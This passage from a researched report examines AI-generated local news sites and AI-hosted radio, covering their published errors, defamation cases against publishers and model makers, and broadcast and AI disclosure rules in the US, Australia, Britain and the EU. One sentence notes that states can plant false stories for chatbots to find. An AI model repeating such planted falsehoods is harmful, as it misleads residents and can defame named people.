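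Newspapers still seem to use much less AI text than the web as a whole. According to one estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), AI wrote or helped write about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that AI rewrote or revised only about 2.5% of news items at three outlets in Turkey. That share was no higher in January 2026 than in 2023, so detector error could account for much of it.

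### Is some coverage better than none?

The tools do some parts of a reporter's job but not others. The table illustrates this with the council's 4–3 vote to postpone its decision on the swimming pool.

| Task | What the tools do | What still needs a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Summarise a recorded meeting, including the vote | Covering meetings that nobody records, and talking to people afterwards |
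| Questioning | Nothing | Asking the member who wavered why she voted to postpone |
| Obtaining records | Collect documents that are already online | Requesting the engineer's unpublished report on the pool, and appealing if the council refuses |
| Checking | Compare a draft with the transcript | Calling the clerk to find out whether the transcript is right |
| Writing | Draft the story | Deciding which part of a three-hour meeting matters |

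Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI and journalism at Northwestern University, told Oremus and Nover that AI struggles to judge how credible a source is or what matters to a community. Current AI agents could probably email a records request or a list of questions to the council, but an official can easily ignore the email if no reporter will follow up. A nervous employee is also unlikely to confide in software. Meeting summaries therefore do more to inform voters than to restrain officials, who can keep embarrassing matters out of the public session.

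For a town with no other coverage, a summary that links to the recording is probably better than nothing. It lets a resident find ten relevant minutes in a three-hour video, and most of it will be true. But the operator may have overlooked existing coverage. In 2023 the Boston Globe repeated a claim that Arlington had no local news organisation, and What Works' *No, Arlington, Mass., is not a news desert* (2023) pointed out that a site called YourArlington was covering the town that same day.

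Kennedy (2026) argues in *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines…* that cheap coverage may also keep a better outlet from starting or surviving. South Shore News has 350 paying subscribers at $80 or more a year, which brings in at least $28,000. That could pay for a good part of one full-time journalist in the eight-station example, but not all. In some towns the site competes with the South Shore Times, which employs reporters. Evans is also considering a print edition, which would let him sell the public notices that Massachusetts law requires officials to place in printed newspapers. Struggling local papers depend on that income. Nobody has shown that the Times, which had about 38,000 visitors a month in June 2026, has lost readers or money to its AI competitor.

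Residents can also cover public meetings, an option overlooked by the argument that AI coverage is "better than nothing". City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, pays residents to attend meetings and take notes through its Documenters programme. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* recommends combining AI with such programmes so that residents' concerns shape the coverage. Paying a resident costs more than $25 a meeting, but a resident can ask the council why it postponed a vote.

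## Who answers when a synthetic outlet is wrong

On 18 July 2026, Prism News's site for McKinley County, New Mexico, published a story about two women robbed and beaten at a Walmart. Further down, the story dated the robbery to 3 March 2020. People shared the story about 250 times on Facebook, and most of the dozens of comments complained about security at the store, one of the main places to buy groceries in Gallup, the county's largest city. *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (Lohmann, 2026) reports that the police chief did not know where Prism had got its information. The police department advised residents on Facebook to rely on "verified sources and/or official government channels".

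Gallup was also dealing with floods and a broken water main. Another Prism story led people to believe that a woman had drowned in the floods, when she had died the year before. At a meeting about the emergency, city officials also had to decide whether to warn the public about Prism.

### From publication to correction

Nobody at Prism was likely to catch the mistake before publication. According to the company's AI disclosure, which Interlochen Public Radio examined, people supervise the publication as a whole but do not edit individual articles. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Lohmann that the McKinley County site seemed to take its stories largely from Facebook posts. If so, a reshared old post may have looked like news. An editor in Gallup might have remembered the robbery, or called the police to check.

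Some readers could have noticed the date, but many people see only the headline and picture on Facebook. The site had about 7,400 followers there, equal to roughly a third of Gallup's population, and a far larger audience than most of Prism's sites.

A resident who wanted a correction could email Prism's help desk. The company corrected several Michigan stories after Interlochen Public Radio contacted it. One had named a teenager who was attacked at a residential facility, although the original report withheld the name. Prism removed the name without acknowledging the error and would not tell Spin Class how the name got into the story. Prism's co-founder, Daniel Koren, said the company corrects mistakes "when we become aware of them", but would not say how it learns of them. In Gallup's case, its chief executive did not answer Lohmann's request for comment.

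That left the police to correct the story, as other forces have had to do. In December 2023, police in Bridgeton, New Jersey, denied that a shooting described in an AI-written NewsBreak article had happened, according to The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened* (2023). ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* describes an app that transcribed radio traffic from other places and wrongly reported a shooting in downtown Columbia, Missouri. In Waco, Texas, an app presented a training exercise as the shooting of an officer, KXXV reports. Police can correct such errors quickly, but they are a poor replacement for a newspaper because residents who get all their crime news from the police can't learn when the police are wrong.

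Prism's software then rewrote the criticism of Prism too. Straight Arrow News found that the site had published an article about officials' warnings over AI news and flood misinformation without mentioning that the warnings were about Prism.

A lawsuit over the Walmart story would have failed against any publisher. The story accused no named person, the robbery was real, and the text included the date. The store could complain of lost business, but it would struggle to identify a false statement. The difference between outlets therefore lies in the steps before a lawsuit.

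| | Prism's site | Licensed radio station | Staffed newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice before publication? | Nobody reads each article | The newsreader, if the station has one | The reporter or editor |
| Who could a resident reach? | A help desk | The station's manager, or the licensee named in FCC records | The reporter, the editor or the publisher |
| Who could correct it? | Staff in Israel, by changing the page | The newsreader, in the next bulletin | The editor, online and in the next issue |
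| Who would pay if the story were defamatory? | A start-up in Israel | The licensee | The newspaper's owner |

The table applies to a station and a newspaper with people at work, but an automated station may have none. The FCC also has little power over inaccurate news.

Having an editor doesn't guarantee accuracy either. During the Texas floods of July 2025, Louis Amestoy, editor of The Kerr County Lead, doubted a rumour that two girls had been found alive in a tree but kept getting messages about it, according to *Reports of 2 girls rescued from a tree fueled false hope* (Fu and Tuquero, 2025). His outlet published the story and later retracted it, TerraDaily reports. The mistake was crueller than Prism's because it gave false hope to the families of missing children. But Amestoy could retract the story under his own name and explain how the mistake had happened.

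At the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming, reporter Aaron Pelczar published quotations that AI had invented, including some attributed to the state's governor. The governor's staff found out only when a journalist at a rival paper called them, Fortune (2024) reports. Pelczar resigned and the editor apologised. The area still had a second newspaper, and Pelczar's byline gave its journalist someone to question.

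### A false story about a named person

KOB's *New Mexico coach shares warning after AI spreads fake articles* reports that Malik Waters, a youth basketball coach, learned from friends that false articles with his photograph were circulating on social media. One claimed that police had arrested him and three of his best players over a drug deal. An invented arrest is a clear case for defamation law, unlike the Walmart story.

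Whoever publishes AI text is normally as liable for it as for any other text. Schneier on Security (2026) explains the older distinction between carriers, such as phone companies, which pass on other people's words, and publishers, such as newspapers, which choose what to print. An operator who puts articles on his own site is a publisher even if he has never read them.

Section 230, a 1996 provision of US law, broadly protects websites from liability for what other people post. It would generally protect Facebook when a user shares a Prism story. But Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose own AI generates the falsehood.

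Fault is usually the harder question. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Newsrooms routinely check an arrest with the police, so an operator who let software publish an arrest story that nobody had read would struggle to argue that he had been careful. David Hoppe, a media lawyer, told Spin Class in *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026) that Prism's publication of the teenager's name could support claims for negligence and for invasion of privacy. The privacy claim doesn't require the information to be false.

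A councillor or other public figure who sues has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The US Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires the publisher to have had serious doubts about the statement's truth. An operator who never reads his articles can't have had doubts about a particular one, so he may be harder for a councillor to sue than an editor who read the story, felt uneasy and ran it anyway. The Court also treats deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. That might cover an operator who chose not to look, but none of the AI cases below tests that argument.

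A letter with proof of the error can make actual malice easier to show. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out that the company's knowledge counts, not the AI's. However, courts mainly consider what a publisher knew when it published. A letter about an article already online may therefore come too late to prove knowledge for that article, but it could be strong evidence if the software later repeats the accusation in a new one.

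### Suing the company that made the model

The best-known AI defamation cases are against the makers of AI systems, and they raise different questions from a suit against a news outlet. If a language model drafted the false report of Waters's arrest, the model's maker supplied that draft to one customer, probably with a warning that it might be wrong, and the outlet then published it as news.

ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia on 19 May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and within 90 minutes he established that it had invented this accusation. The court found that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.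 It also found neither negligence nor actual malice, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* argues that Walters's case was so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance for other cases.

A synthetic news site would have trouble using the same defence. Its readers see a finished story, often under a reporter's name, and may not know that software wrote it. Walters also failed to show what a careful AI company would have done differently, but a court could compare a news site's conduct with ordinary journalistic practice.

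Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm. It says Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after seeing such claims, according to the complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable.

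The main issue in the Delaware lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is whether Google had been notified of false statements by its AI. He says he wrote to Google's legal department about them on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His complaint lists 22 more false statements between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, the judge let the case proceed (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She held that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the statements. At this stage, he needed only to show that this was possible, and the letters might have told those people about the errors while they could still act. She did not decide whether he will succeed. He had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative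 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026 and treated a Google AI Overview as Google's own statement. The overview had connected two publishers to a warning about a different company. Google argued that it was merely passing on other people's content, as a search engine does when it lists links, UTS (2026) reports. The court disagreed, and it also rejected the argument that users could check the summary themselves. It ordered Google to stop making the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs, but Google said it would appeal, according to Connor. PPC Land describes the order as a preliminary injunction, so it stops the statements without awarding damages. That would still help someone like Waters, who presumably wants the articles gone more than he wants money.

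PPC Land, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of October 2025. The 2026 rulings in the Wolf River and Starbuck cases did not award damages either. Someone defamed by a synthetic outlet has a simpler claim against the outlet than against the model's maker, but the maker is easier to find and has more money.

### Finding the owner

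Anyone who registers a web address has to give the registrar contact details, but public records often omit them, and privacy services list their own name instead of the owner's. A person who wants to sue an anonymous site can sue an unknown defendant, then ask the court to order the registrar or hosting company to identify its customer. That costs money, and the customer may have given a false name. Many states also allow only a year to sue for defamation.

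Courts don't automatically grant orders to identify anonymous publishers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a councillor in a small Delaware town tried to identify someone who had insulted him on a local website. The state's supreme court refused because he had not produced enough evidence that the posts were defamatory. This requirement protects residents who criticise their council anonymously, but it also makes it harder to identify who runs a synthetic outlet.

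Invented bylines also leave no reporter who can be asked for her notes or testify about what she knew. In April 2026, "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to request a written interview. The message came from a generic address and included the title of the article that Chen had supposedly not yet written. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that Tyler Johnston, who investigates AI companies for the Midas Project, examined the site's code and linked it to a public relations firm. Source code had also helped to identify Drew Chapin as the owner of the South Florida Standard, and a more careful operator might have stayed hidden in either case. Futurism's *Sloperation Down* reports that an unnamed administrator had denied any connection with Chapin before he admitted owning the site.

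Prism's founders used their own names, so people in Gallup could identify its owners. But a New Mexico resident who sued would have had to serve legal papers in Israel and, after winning, might have needed an Israeli court to collect the money. Prism suspended all activity in August, so there might have been little left to collect. Its lead investor, Flex Capital, is an American venture capital fund, but Hoppe told Spin Class that courts seldom hold investors responsible just for funding a company. He thought that could change if an investor had a seat on the board and kept funding the company after learning of a pattern of harm. When Spin Class first contacted Auren Hoffman, a partner at Flex, he said he had not heard of Prism.

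### Removal by platforms

Since lawsuits are slow and owners are hard to reach, platforms often have the most practical power over a synthetic outlet. Google didn't need a court order to remove National Today's AI section from its search results, and the removal ended most of the section's reach. Facebook could have done the same to Prism in Gallup by removing its page.

Apple tells publishers on its news app that they are responsible for the accuracy of everything they publish there, including AI-generated and third-party content. It encourages them to explain how they used AI, and warns that it could suspend the channels of those who use AI to mislead readers. A publisher that depends on the app therefore has a reason to answer Apple even if it ignores complaints from residents.

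Platform removal is better suited to stopping an outlet than to correcting an error. It can take down hundreds of accurate articles along with a false one, and it compensates nobody. Platforms also choose which cases to act on, and a coach in New Mexico can't count on the attention that a magazine's investigation brought to National Today. If a platform removes a legitimate small outlet by mistake, readers may lose their only local news while the editor tries to reach someone at the platform.

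### Copies in search engines and chatbots

Correcting a story at its source doesn't correct the copies. Chatbots can pass on synthetic local news, as ChatGPT did with National Today's articles. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots repeat false local stories.

Starbuck alleges in his case that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. That figure is nearly worthless as a measure of how far the falsehoods spread, because it comes from the same software he accuses of making things up. Adams accepted it only as a possibility that Starbuck could try to prove later.

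To measure this properly, researchers would start with errors that a synthetic site is known to have made, such as the drowning in Gallup, and ask several chatbots about those events before and after a correction. They would need to check the sources in each answer, because a chatbot can also invent a local falsehood on its own. Wolf River, for example, says that none of the pages Google's AI cited contained the claims it made about the company. PPC Land reports that competitors mentioned those claims to potential customers and that a Reddit user who had seen them called the company a "possible devil corp". States can also plant false stories for chatbots to find.

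The danger is probably greatest in small towns with few other sources. If twenty outlets report an election result, one false version will stand out. But a chatbot asked about a robbery in Gallup may find only Prism's version and the police department's Facebook post.

### Conventional outlets also ignore corrections

Defenders of synthetic outlets could reply, with good evidence, that the newspapers these outlets replace were not very accountable either. In a 2007 study of ten US newspapers, the journalism researcher Scott Maier found that the papers published corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors. Many papers and stations belong to investment funds that their audiences couldn't name. Established outlets can also give fake ones a wider audience. Spin Class' *I Caught POLITICO and the New York Times Laundering Pink Slime "News"* argues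 that this happened with a political story that a supposed local outlet had promoted.

Conventional newsrooms have also unknowingly published work produced with AI, and Press Gazette keeps a list of cases. The Mississippi Free Press admitted that it had published an AI-written column by a fake author, whom it began to suspect only when the name on an invoice didn't match. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT. Both outlets dealt with the problem openly, but the list doesn't include cases that never became public, so the full number is unknown.

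Maier's result makes it hard to claim that newspapers reliably correct their mistakes. But if an editor ignores a complaint, the resident can still go to the publisher or a rival outlet. If the story is defamatory, a lawyer knows where to send the legal papers. When an anonymous site ignores the first email, the complaint may end there.

A synthetic outlet could offer much the same remedies without hiring reporters, but someone would have to handle the complaints. If each of Prism's 200 sites had received one complaint a week, its four employees would have had 50 each. At half an hour per complaint, that would have taken each employee 25 hours a week. Checking a six-year-old robbery with the Gallup police could easily take more than half an hour.

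## Broadcast licence duties and AI disclosure rules

A radio station that ignores complaints can, in theory, lose its licence, but a website doesn't need one. Since 1927, US law has required broadcasters to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the FCC (2026) reminded them of this in a notice on 28 May. The FCC described a licence as an exchange in which the government lets a station use a frequency for free and keeps everyone else off it, and the station has to air programmes that meet the needs of its community. The FCC added that newspapers and streaming services can operate "without any regard for the public interest".

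### What a US licensee owes

The public interest standard leaves most decisions to the licensee. Several other rules are more specific, but a station with no human hosts could comply with all of them.

| Rule | What the station must do | How a station with only synthetic hosts could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly list | Describe the main local issues it covered, with the date, time, length and title of each programme | Software covers the issues and drafts the list |
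| Public file | Post the lists, ownership details and records of political advertising online | An employee uploads them |
| Sponsor identification | Tell listeners who paid for sponsored material | The synthetic voice reads out the sponsor's name |
| Emergency alerts | Maintain alert equipment, test it and relay national alerts | The equipment interrupts the programme automatically |
| Hoaxes | Never knowingly air a false report of a crime or catastrophe that foreseeably causes substantial public harm | The owner doesn't order or approve one |
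| News distortion | Never deliberately falsify or slant the news | The owner doesn't instruct the software to do so |

The quarterly list requirement comes closest to a duty to cover local affairs. According to CommLawCenter, a blog by communications lawyers, each station must air a reasonable amount of programming about significant local issues and post its list by the tenth day after the quarter ends, which makes 32 lists over an eight-year licence. No rule sets a minimum number of minutes, and the list doesn't show whether the station got its facts right. If a synthetic host misreports a council vote, the bulletin still counts as coverage of a local issue.

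The alert rules are also weaker than listeners might expect. Stations must relay national alerts, but they can choose whether to relay state and local ones, such as a warning about an ammonia cloud. Stations also don't need staff on site, because the FCC has allowed them to run unattended since 1995.

The hoax and distortion rules depend on what the licensee knew or intended. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FCC acts on distortion complaints only if evidence from outside the broadcast shows an intent to mislead. Showing that the licensee should have known a story was false isn't enough. It is therefore hard to punish an owner who lets software broadcast scripts that nobody has read, just as it may be hard for a councillor to sue that owner for defamation.

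The FCC accepts "written or oral instructions from station management" as evidence of news distortion, and a prompt is a written instruction. If an owner tells a language model to make a candidate look dishonest, the prompt could be clearer proof of distortion than investigators usually find in a human newsroom, but only if the station has kept it.

### The end of the main studio rule

Until the FCC abolished the rule in 2017, every station also had to have a main studio in or near its community, staffed during business hours. The FCC says the rule was meant to encourage the use of "local talent and ideas" and bring stations into contact with residents. The majority that voted to drop it argued that people could now phone or email a station and read its public file online. Stations must still have a local or toll-free telephone number.

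The main studio rule did less for local programming than its name suggests, because in 1987 the FCC abolished a companion rule that had required stations to produce a minimum share of their non-network programmes locally. For the next thirty years, a station could employ a manager and a receptionist in town and air a show recorded in another state. The main studio rule was still in force in 2002, when the Boise station passed off a San Diego host as local.

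Abolishing the rule probably made more difference to complaints. Under the old rule, a council clerk whose calls went unanswered could drive to the studio and ask for the manager. Now the free number may connect to a production hub in another time zone, where the staff don't know about the pool.

### How rarely the FCC refuses a renewal

Stations must renew their licences every eight years. The FCC must renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and has shown no pattern of abuse in its minor violations. In 1996 Congress barred the agency from comparing a station with a rival who wants the same frequency. A resident who objects to a renewal therefore has to show that the station is unfit, which is much harder than showing that someone else would do better.

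Refusals are rare, and the FCC usually has other options. It can fine a station, renew its licence for a shorter term, attach conditions or order a hearing. The cases the FCC cites in its May notice suggest how serious a station's failings must be before it orders a hearing. One station had run a dangerous contest in which a contestant died. Its owner, Entercom, gave up the licence before the hearing. Another station had been off the air for long periods and had operated at reduced power.

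The next round of US radio licence renewals begins in June 2027, and some applicants will have used AI hosts since their last renewal. The FCC would have no obvious reason to refuse such a station if it had posted its quarterly issues/programs lists, tested its alert equipment and stayed on the air.

### No US rule against synthetic hosts

No current federal rule stops a station from using only synthetic hosts or requires it to tell listeners that it does so. The FCC's May notice mentions neither hosts nor AI. Some states, including Tennessee, restrict cloning a real person's voice without consent, but these laws protect that person, not the audience.

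The FCC came closest to a disclosure rule in July 2024, when its *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) proposed one for political adverts. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have had to ask each political advertiser whether an advert contained AI-generated material and tell the audience if it did. The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to consult on the proposal.

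Brendan Carr, one of the two opponents, accused the majority in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (Carr, 2024) of changing the rules for political speech "at the eleventh hour" before an election, at the request of the Democratic National Committee. He also objected that the agency's powers cover only broadcasting, cable and satellite, so the same advert could carry a warning on television and none online (S&P Global, 2024). The chairman of the Federal Election Commission claimed that his agency had sole authority over such disclaimers. FIRE (2024), a free-speech group, told the FCC that the agency seemed to be looking for "opportunities to plant its flag" in a new field.

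The proposal never became a rule, and Carr has chaired the FCC since January 2025, so a revival is unlikely while he holds the post. The proposal covered only adverts, so it wouldn't have affected AI Ashley, who was a host. Carr was right that it would have treated identical adverts differently, a problem with every rule that depends on a broadcasting licence.

### Australia's notice about synthetic hosts

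Australia has had a disclosure rule since 1 July 2026, a little over a year after CADA's owner admitted that the Sydney station had used a synthetic host without telling listeners. The industry body Commercial Radio & Audio wrote the rule into its *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026), which the broadcasting regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registered. According to ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026), this is the first Australian broadcasting code to deal with AI.

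The code applies when an AI-generated voice hosts a news programme, or any other programme that the station schedules at least once a month. The station must then provide "appropriate transparency", which it can do by telling listeners during that episode or a later one, posting a notice on its website or social media, or using any other method it considers appropriate. CADA could have complied with one sentence on its website, which someone listening in a car would not have seen.

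The rule doesn't apply to weather, traffic reports, music or adverts within a programme. Nor does a station need to give notice when a human host reads a script written entirely by AI. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that streaming is also exempt. In ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, the regulator's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, asks stations to voluntarily extend the code's safeguards to on-demand streaming and warns that new regulations may follow if they don't. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, told Dudley-Nicholson that the rule was "not close to good enough". ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice* lists the separate codes for community stations and the national broadcasters.

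The code's older provisions may do more for accountability. Stations must correct significant errors in a timely manner once they are obvious or someone has demonstrated them, whereas the US rules above don't require corrections. Each station must also name a contact for emergencies during and outside business hours.

The complaints procedure is slower. A phone call doesn't normally count as a formal complaint, so the clerk would have to write a letter or fill in an online form within 30 days of the broadcast. She would also need to have heard the bulletin herself. The station then has 30 business days to reply, and it doesn't breach the accuracy rule if it makes a suitable correction in that time. The council may have held its postponed vote by then.

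The regulator, ACMA, can do little about a first breach beyond adding a condition to the station's licence or accepting a formal promise to improve, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). If the station breaks the new condition, ACMA issues an official direction, and a court can impose a penalty only if the station defies that direction.

Enforcement can take years. KIIS, a Sydney station with the same owner as CADA, broke the code's decency rule in 2020 and several times afterwards, but the regulator, ACMA, did not impose extra conditions until March 2026 (*New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees*, 2026). Another Sydney station, 2UE, had to pay A$360,000 over a presenter's undisclosed commercial deals because he had broken a standard that ACMA itself had set. Australia's AI rule would therefore have more force if ACMA made it a standard.

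### Britain's rule on where news comes from

The UK's Media Act 2024 regulates where local news comes from, not the voice that reads it. Ofcom's *Local news and information on analogue commercial radio* (2026) describes the regulator's new duty to require local analogue stations to broadcast local news and information regularly, including "locally-gathered" news. In exchange, the Act dropped requirements on music formats and locally made programmes.

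Of the rules described here, only the British one requires reporting. A British station could apparently use a synthetic host all day and still comply, provided that someone gathers news in the area. If a reporter attends the council meeting and a synthetic voice reads her story, residents still get the original reporting that the Act is meant to preserve. They get much less from a human presenter in London who reads out a rewritten press release.

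The duty covers only stations with an analogue licence, but most British radio listening is now digital. A station that broadcasts in both analogue and digital keeps the duty for as long as it thinks its analogue signal is worth keeping.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's disclosure rules, set out in Article 50 of the AI Act, apply to anyone who publishes AI output, with or without a broadcasting licence. Under the Act's timetable, they have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving the makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but the proposal did not change publishers' duties.

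Publishers must disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Prism News, whose staff didn't edit individual articles, would have had to label nearly everything. The Cleveland Plain Dealer could have left off its labels because an editor and a reporter check each draft.

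This exemption is a reasonable test of whether a source is accountable, but the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. Nota's part-time editors could have claimed to review every story, even though one of them was copying other outlets' work.

For audio, publishers have to disclose a "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated material that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of a real presenter fits this definition, as does OFF Radio Kraków's interview with a dead poet. An invented host, such as one of that station's three presenters, may not, because she resembles nobody in particular. A station could therefore have to disclose a clone of a host who had consented, but not a host it had invented. One could argue that any realistic voice resembles an existing kind of thing, a human being, but that reading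 would make the word "existing" nearly redundant.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The law also covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, but regulators would have to find those operators before enforcing it.

### New York's bill

New York may become the first US state to regulate how newsrooms use AI. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice on news content that generative AI "substantially" created. Websites would have to put the notice at the top of the page, and radio stations would have to read it aloud at the start. The bill covers anything accessible in the state, including newsletters, podcasts and entertainment programmes. A court could impose a penalty of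 $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

New York would not require a label on content that is eligible for copyright. US copyright protects only what a human author created, so this exemption depends on creative work, not fact-checking. If an editor compares an AI draft about the pool with the council's minutes and finds nothing to change, she meets the EU's test, but New York would require a label because the article probably contains no human authorship. Another editor who rewrites half the draft without checking any facts could omit the label in New York. The EU's test is better at identifying articles that someone will answer for.

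The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that newsrooms would have to answer an unsettled copyright question for every item. It predicts that small newsrooms would either label everything or stop using AI. The penalties make this fear plausible. If a court treated each article as a separate offence, a site that published four unlabelled articles a day could owe $596,000 after 30 days. Cautious local editors would take that risk more seriously than the anonymous owners of synthetic sites, who might never receive the bill.

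Supporters of New York's FAIR News Act reply that voluntary rules don't bind anyone. Newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will, as union leader Jon Schleuss points out in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Critics quoted there worry that in other states, officials hostile to the press might use a similar law to punish particular outlets.

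Both chambers of the state legislature passed the bill in June (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature*, 2026), but on 1 October it was still awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul. She may not sign it. On 20 November she vetoed a different AI bill, which had passed almost unanimously and would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She objected that it covered artistic work as well as factual claims and might violate free-speech protections. The news bill is narrower, but it includes entertainment programmes, so it could face the same objection.

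### The rules applied to two synthetic outlets

Suppose a company runs a licensed commercial music station. A synthetic voice cloned from a former presenter hosts every show and reads AI-written news scripts. The company also runs a local news website with invented bylines. Nobody checks the scripts or the articles, and neither outlet mentions AI. The table shows how each rule would apply if both outlets operated where that rule is in force.

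| Rule | AI-hosted licensed station | Unlicensed AI website |
|---|---|---|
| US licence duties | Apply, but permit synthetic hosts and require no notice about them | Don't apply |
| Australian radio code | Requires a notice, which can be on the station's website | Doesn't apply |
| UK Media Act | Requires some locally gathered news if the station is analogue, whatever voice reads it | Doesn't apply |
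| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires disclosure of the cloned voice | Requires a label, because nobody reviews the articles |
| New York's bill, if it becomes law | Requires a spoken notice, because AI wrote the scripts | Requires a label at the top of each page |

Rules that depend on a broadcasting licence don't apply to the website. The EU and New York rules do, but they wouldn't fix its main defects. If a reader in Gallup had seen "AI-generated" above a report of a robbery from six years earlier, she might have been more careful about sharing it, but she still wouldn't have known whom to call. A separate EU law requires commercial websites to give the provider's name and address, but an operator who invents reporters may well give false details.

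The station could satisfy the American and Australian rules without employing any journalists. British rules would require it to have someone gather news, but would not require the same of a local website.

### The case for and against stronger licensing

Licensing is the only measure here that applies directly to owners. The regulator already knows who the licensee is, so nobody has to search a website's source code to identify the owner. As UTS explains, broadcasting law puts its duties on the company, not the presenter, so they apply equally when the presenter is software. The buyer in the eight-station example paid $30 million, or $3.75 million a station. Most of that value depends on the right to broadcast, so even a small risk of losing a licence should worry an owner more than a $5,000 penalty.

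The government can use the same power to punish news it dislikes. US law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, but the agency can still put pressure on a station because it decides whether the station has served the public. In September 2025, Carr suggested that stations carrying Jimmy Kimmel's ABC talk show could face fines or lose their licences over the comedian's remarks, and ABC suspended the show for several days. In April 2026, the FCC ordered ABC's owner, Disney, to apply early to renew all its station licences. An owner under such pressure has to pay lawyers and may tell journalists to be careful, even if the FCC eventually renews every licence.

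The FCC answers that a licence is a temporary privilege, and quotes the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling that refusing one in the public interest "is not a denial of free speech". Carr's supporters can add that a public interest standard means little if the agency never enforces it, and the history of licence renewals lends them some support. But an FCC that could demand better local news would also have to decide which news was better, and political appointees would make that decision.

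The legal argument for strict duties is weaker for radio than for television because it rests on the scarcity of frequencies, and the FCC notes that there are far fewer television stations than radio stations. Stricter duties could also drive owners online, where they can stream the same synthetic hosts without a licence. The stations that stayed on the air would bear costs that their online competitors avoid.

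Some duties would be hard to abuse because they don't require anyone to judge the news. A regulator could make stations announce synthetic hosts on air, or publish how many hours a week they are live and local. FIRE's objection to compelled disclosures would still apply to the announcements. It wouldn't apply to a rule like Australia's, which requires a designated emergency contact at all hours. Such a rule would cost far less than a night host and would have given the police in Minot someone to call.

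## How political groups and foreign states use fake local outlets

A foreign government can't hold a US broadcasting licence, but it can rent time on a licensed station or set up a website named after an American town and made to pass for a local newspaper. Such websites are called pink slime sites, and American political groups run many more of them than foreign governments do.

### What a local name is worth

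In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of US adults had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, compared with 56% for national ones. A voter who would ignore a campaign advert may therefore read the same claims if they appear under the name of a town paper.

An operator can also set up a site long before it is needed. Philip Napoli, who studies these networks at Duke University, calls them "sleeper sites" that "spring to life" when a political moment arrives, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’*. A site that has listed basketball scores for two years before publishing attacks on a candidate looks more established than one that appeared last week.

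A fake local outlet also gives people a source to cite when they share a false story. In September 2024, a website calling itself KBSF, a San Francisco television station, reported that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, had hit a girl with her car in 2011 and driven away. Neither the station nor the accident was real. Microsoft's researchers concluded that a Russian group had made the accompanying video with an actor and that the website was only days old. The video drew millions of views on social media, where people could share it as the work of a local newsroom.

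### Metric Media's 1,200 sites

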